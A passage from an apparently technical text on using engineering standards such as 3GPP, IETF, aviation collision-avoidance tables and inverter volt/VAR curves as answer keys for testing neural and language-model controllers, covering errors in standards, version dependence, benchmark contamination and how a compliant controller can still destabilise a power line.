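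These benchmarks also cover only what the standards contain, and the standards do not specify most of a controller's decisions. For example, 3GPP lets the base station decide whether to move a phone when the neighbouring cell is nearly full. CellularS2-Bench therefore has no correct answer for that decision, and even a model that has learned every handover clause still has to make it.

### Objections to standards as an answer key

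Standards contain mistakes, and their publishers amend them. If a collision avoidance table has the wrong entry for one state, a network that matches the table will give the wrong advice there and still score 100%. Checking only for agreement cannot reveal such an error, so the engineer also needs an independent check, such as Bak and Tran's search for collisions. When the publisher corrects the entry, the developers have to repeat the comparison and perhaps the training. Training took Christensen and colleagues about 77 hours for HCAS and 269 for VCAS, which is manageable if the table changes once a year but would be a burden if it changed every week.

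The correct answer can also depend on the version of the standard. CellularS2-Bench uses Release 17 of the 3GPP specifications, while equipment built to Release 19 may have to follow a changed clause. The tester can record the version used and check each product against the version its maker claims to support. This doesn't help with a property of a whole network with equipment from several releases, because the tester first has to work out which clauses apply to each connection.

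A language model may also have read the answers during training, since 3GPP and the IETF publish their documents openly and Xie and colleagues have put their benchmark online. A model trained on the benchmark's answers could get a high score without being able to apply the standard to a new case. Testers can reduce this risk by changing the numbers. For event A3, a tester can invent two signal strengths and a set of offsets, then ask whether the phone should send a report. The answer appears in no document, so the model has to apply the formula. This concern hardly applies to Aurora, which learned from simulated links and has never processed the text of a standard.

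A controller can also follow a standard exactly and still do harm. The sloping part of the voltage curve above has a gradient of 0.44 / 0.06, or about 7.3. Suppose the inverters along a rural power line could together shift its voltage by 15% of the nominal value at full rated power. In a simple model where they all respond at once, each correction is then 7.3 × 0.15 ≈ 1.1 times as large as the error that caused it. A voltage error of 1% becomes 1.1% in the opposite direction, then about 1.2% in the original direction, and the swings grow until the inverters reach their limits. If the inverters could shift the voltage by only 10%, the factor would be about 0.73 and the swings would die out. *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules of Inverters using Deep Learning* gives the general condition for stability, which depends on the electricity network as well as the curve. An engineer therefore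 has to check the inverters and the network together, because checking each inverter against the curve would not reveal the instability.

Conversely, a better controller can depart from an outdated standard. *Reluplex* notes that a neural network can sometimes outperform the collision avoidance table it was trained on, because its output varies smoothly between the table's points. Treating every disagreement as a failure would hide such improvements, but accepting disagreements on the developer's word would make the standard pointless. How to handle a disagreement depends on who could be hurt. In congestion control, the IETF's process lets the community accept a departure from a SHOULD criterion and document why. In aviation, other pilots and air traffic controllers may rely on the standard behaviour, so a developer with a better advisory should propose a change to the table and keep following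 the current one until the standards body approves the change.
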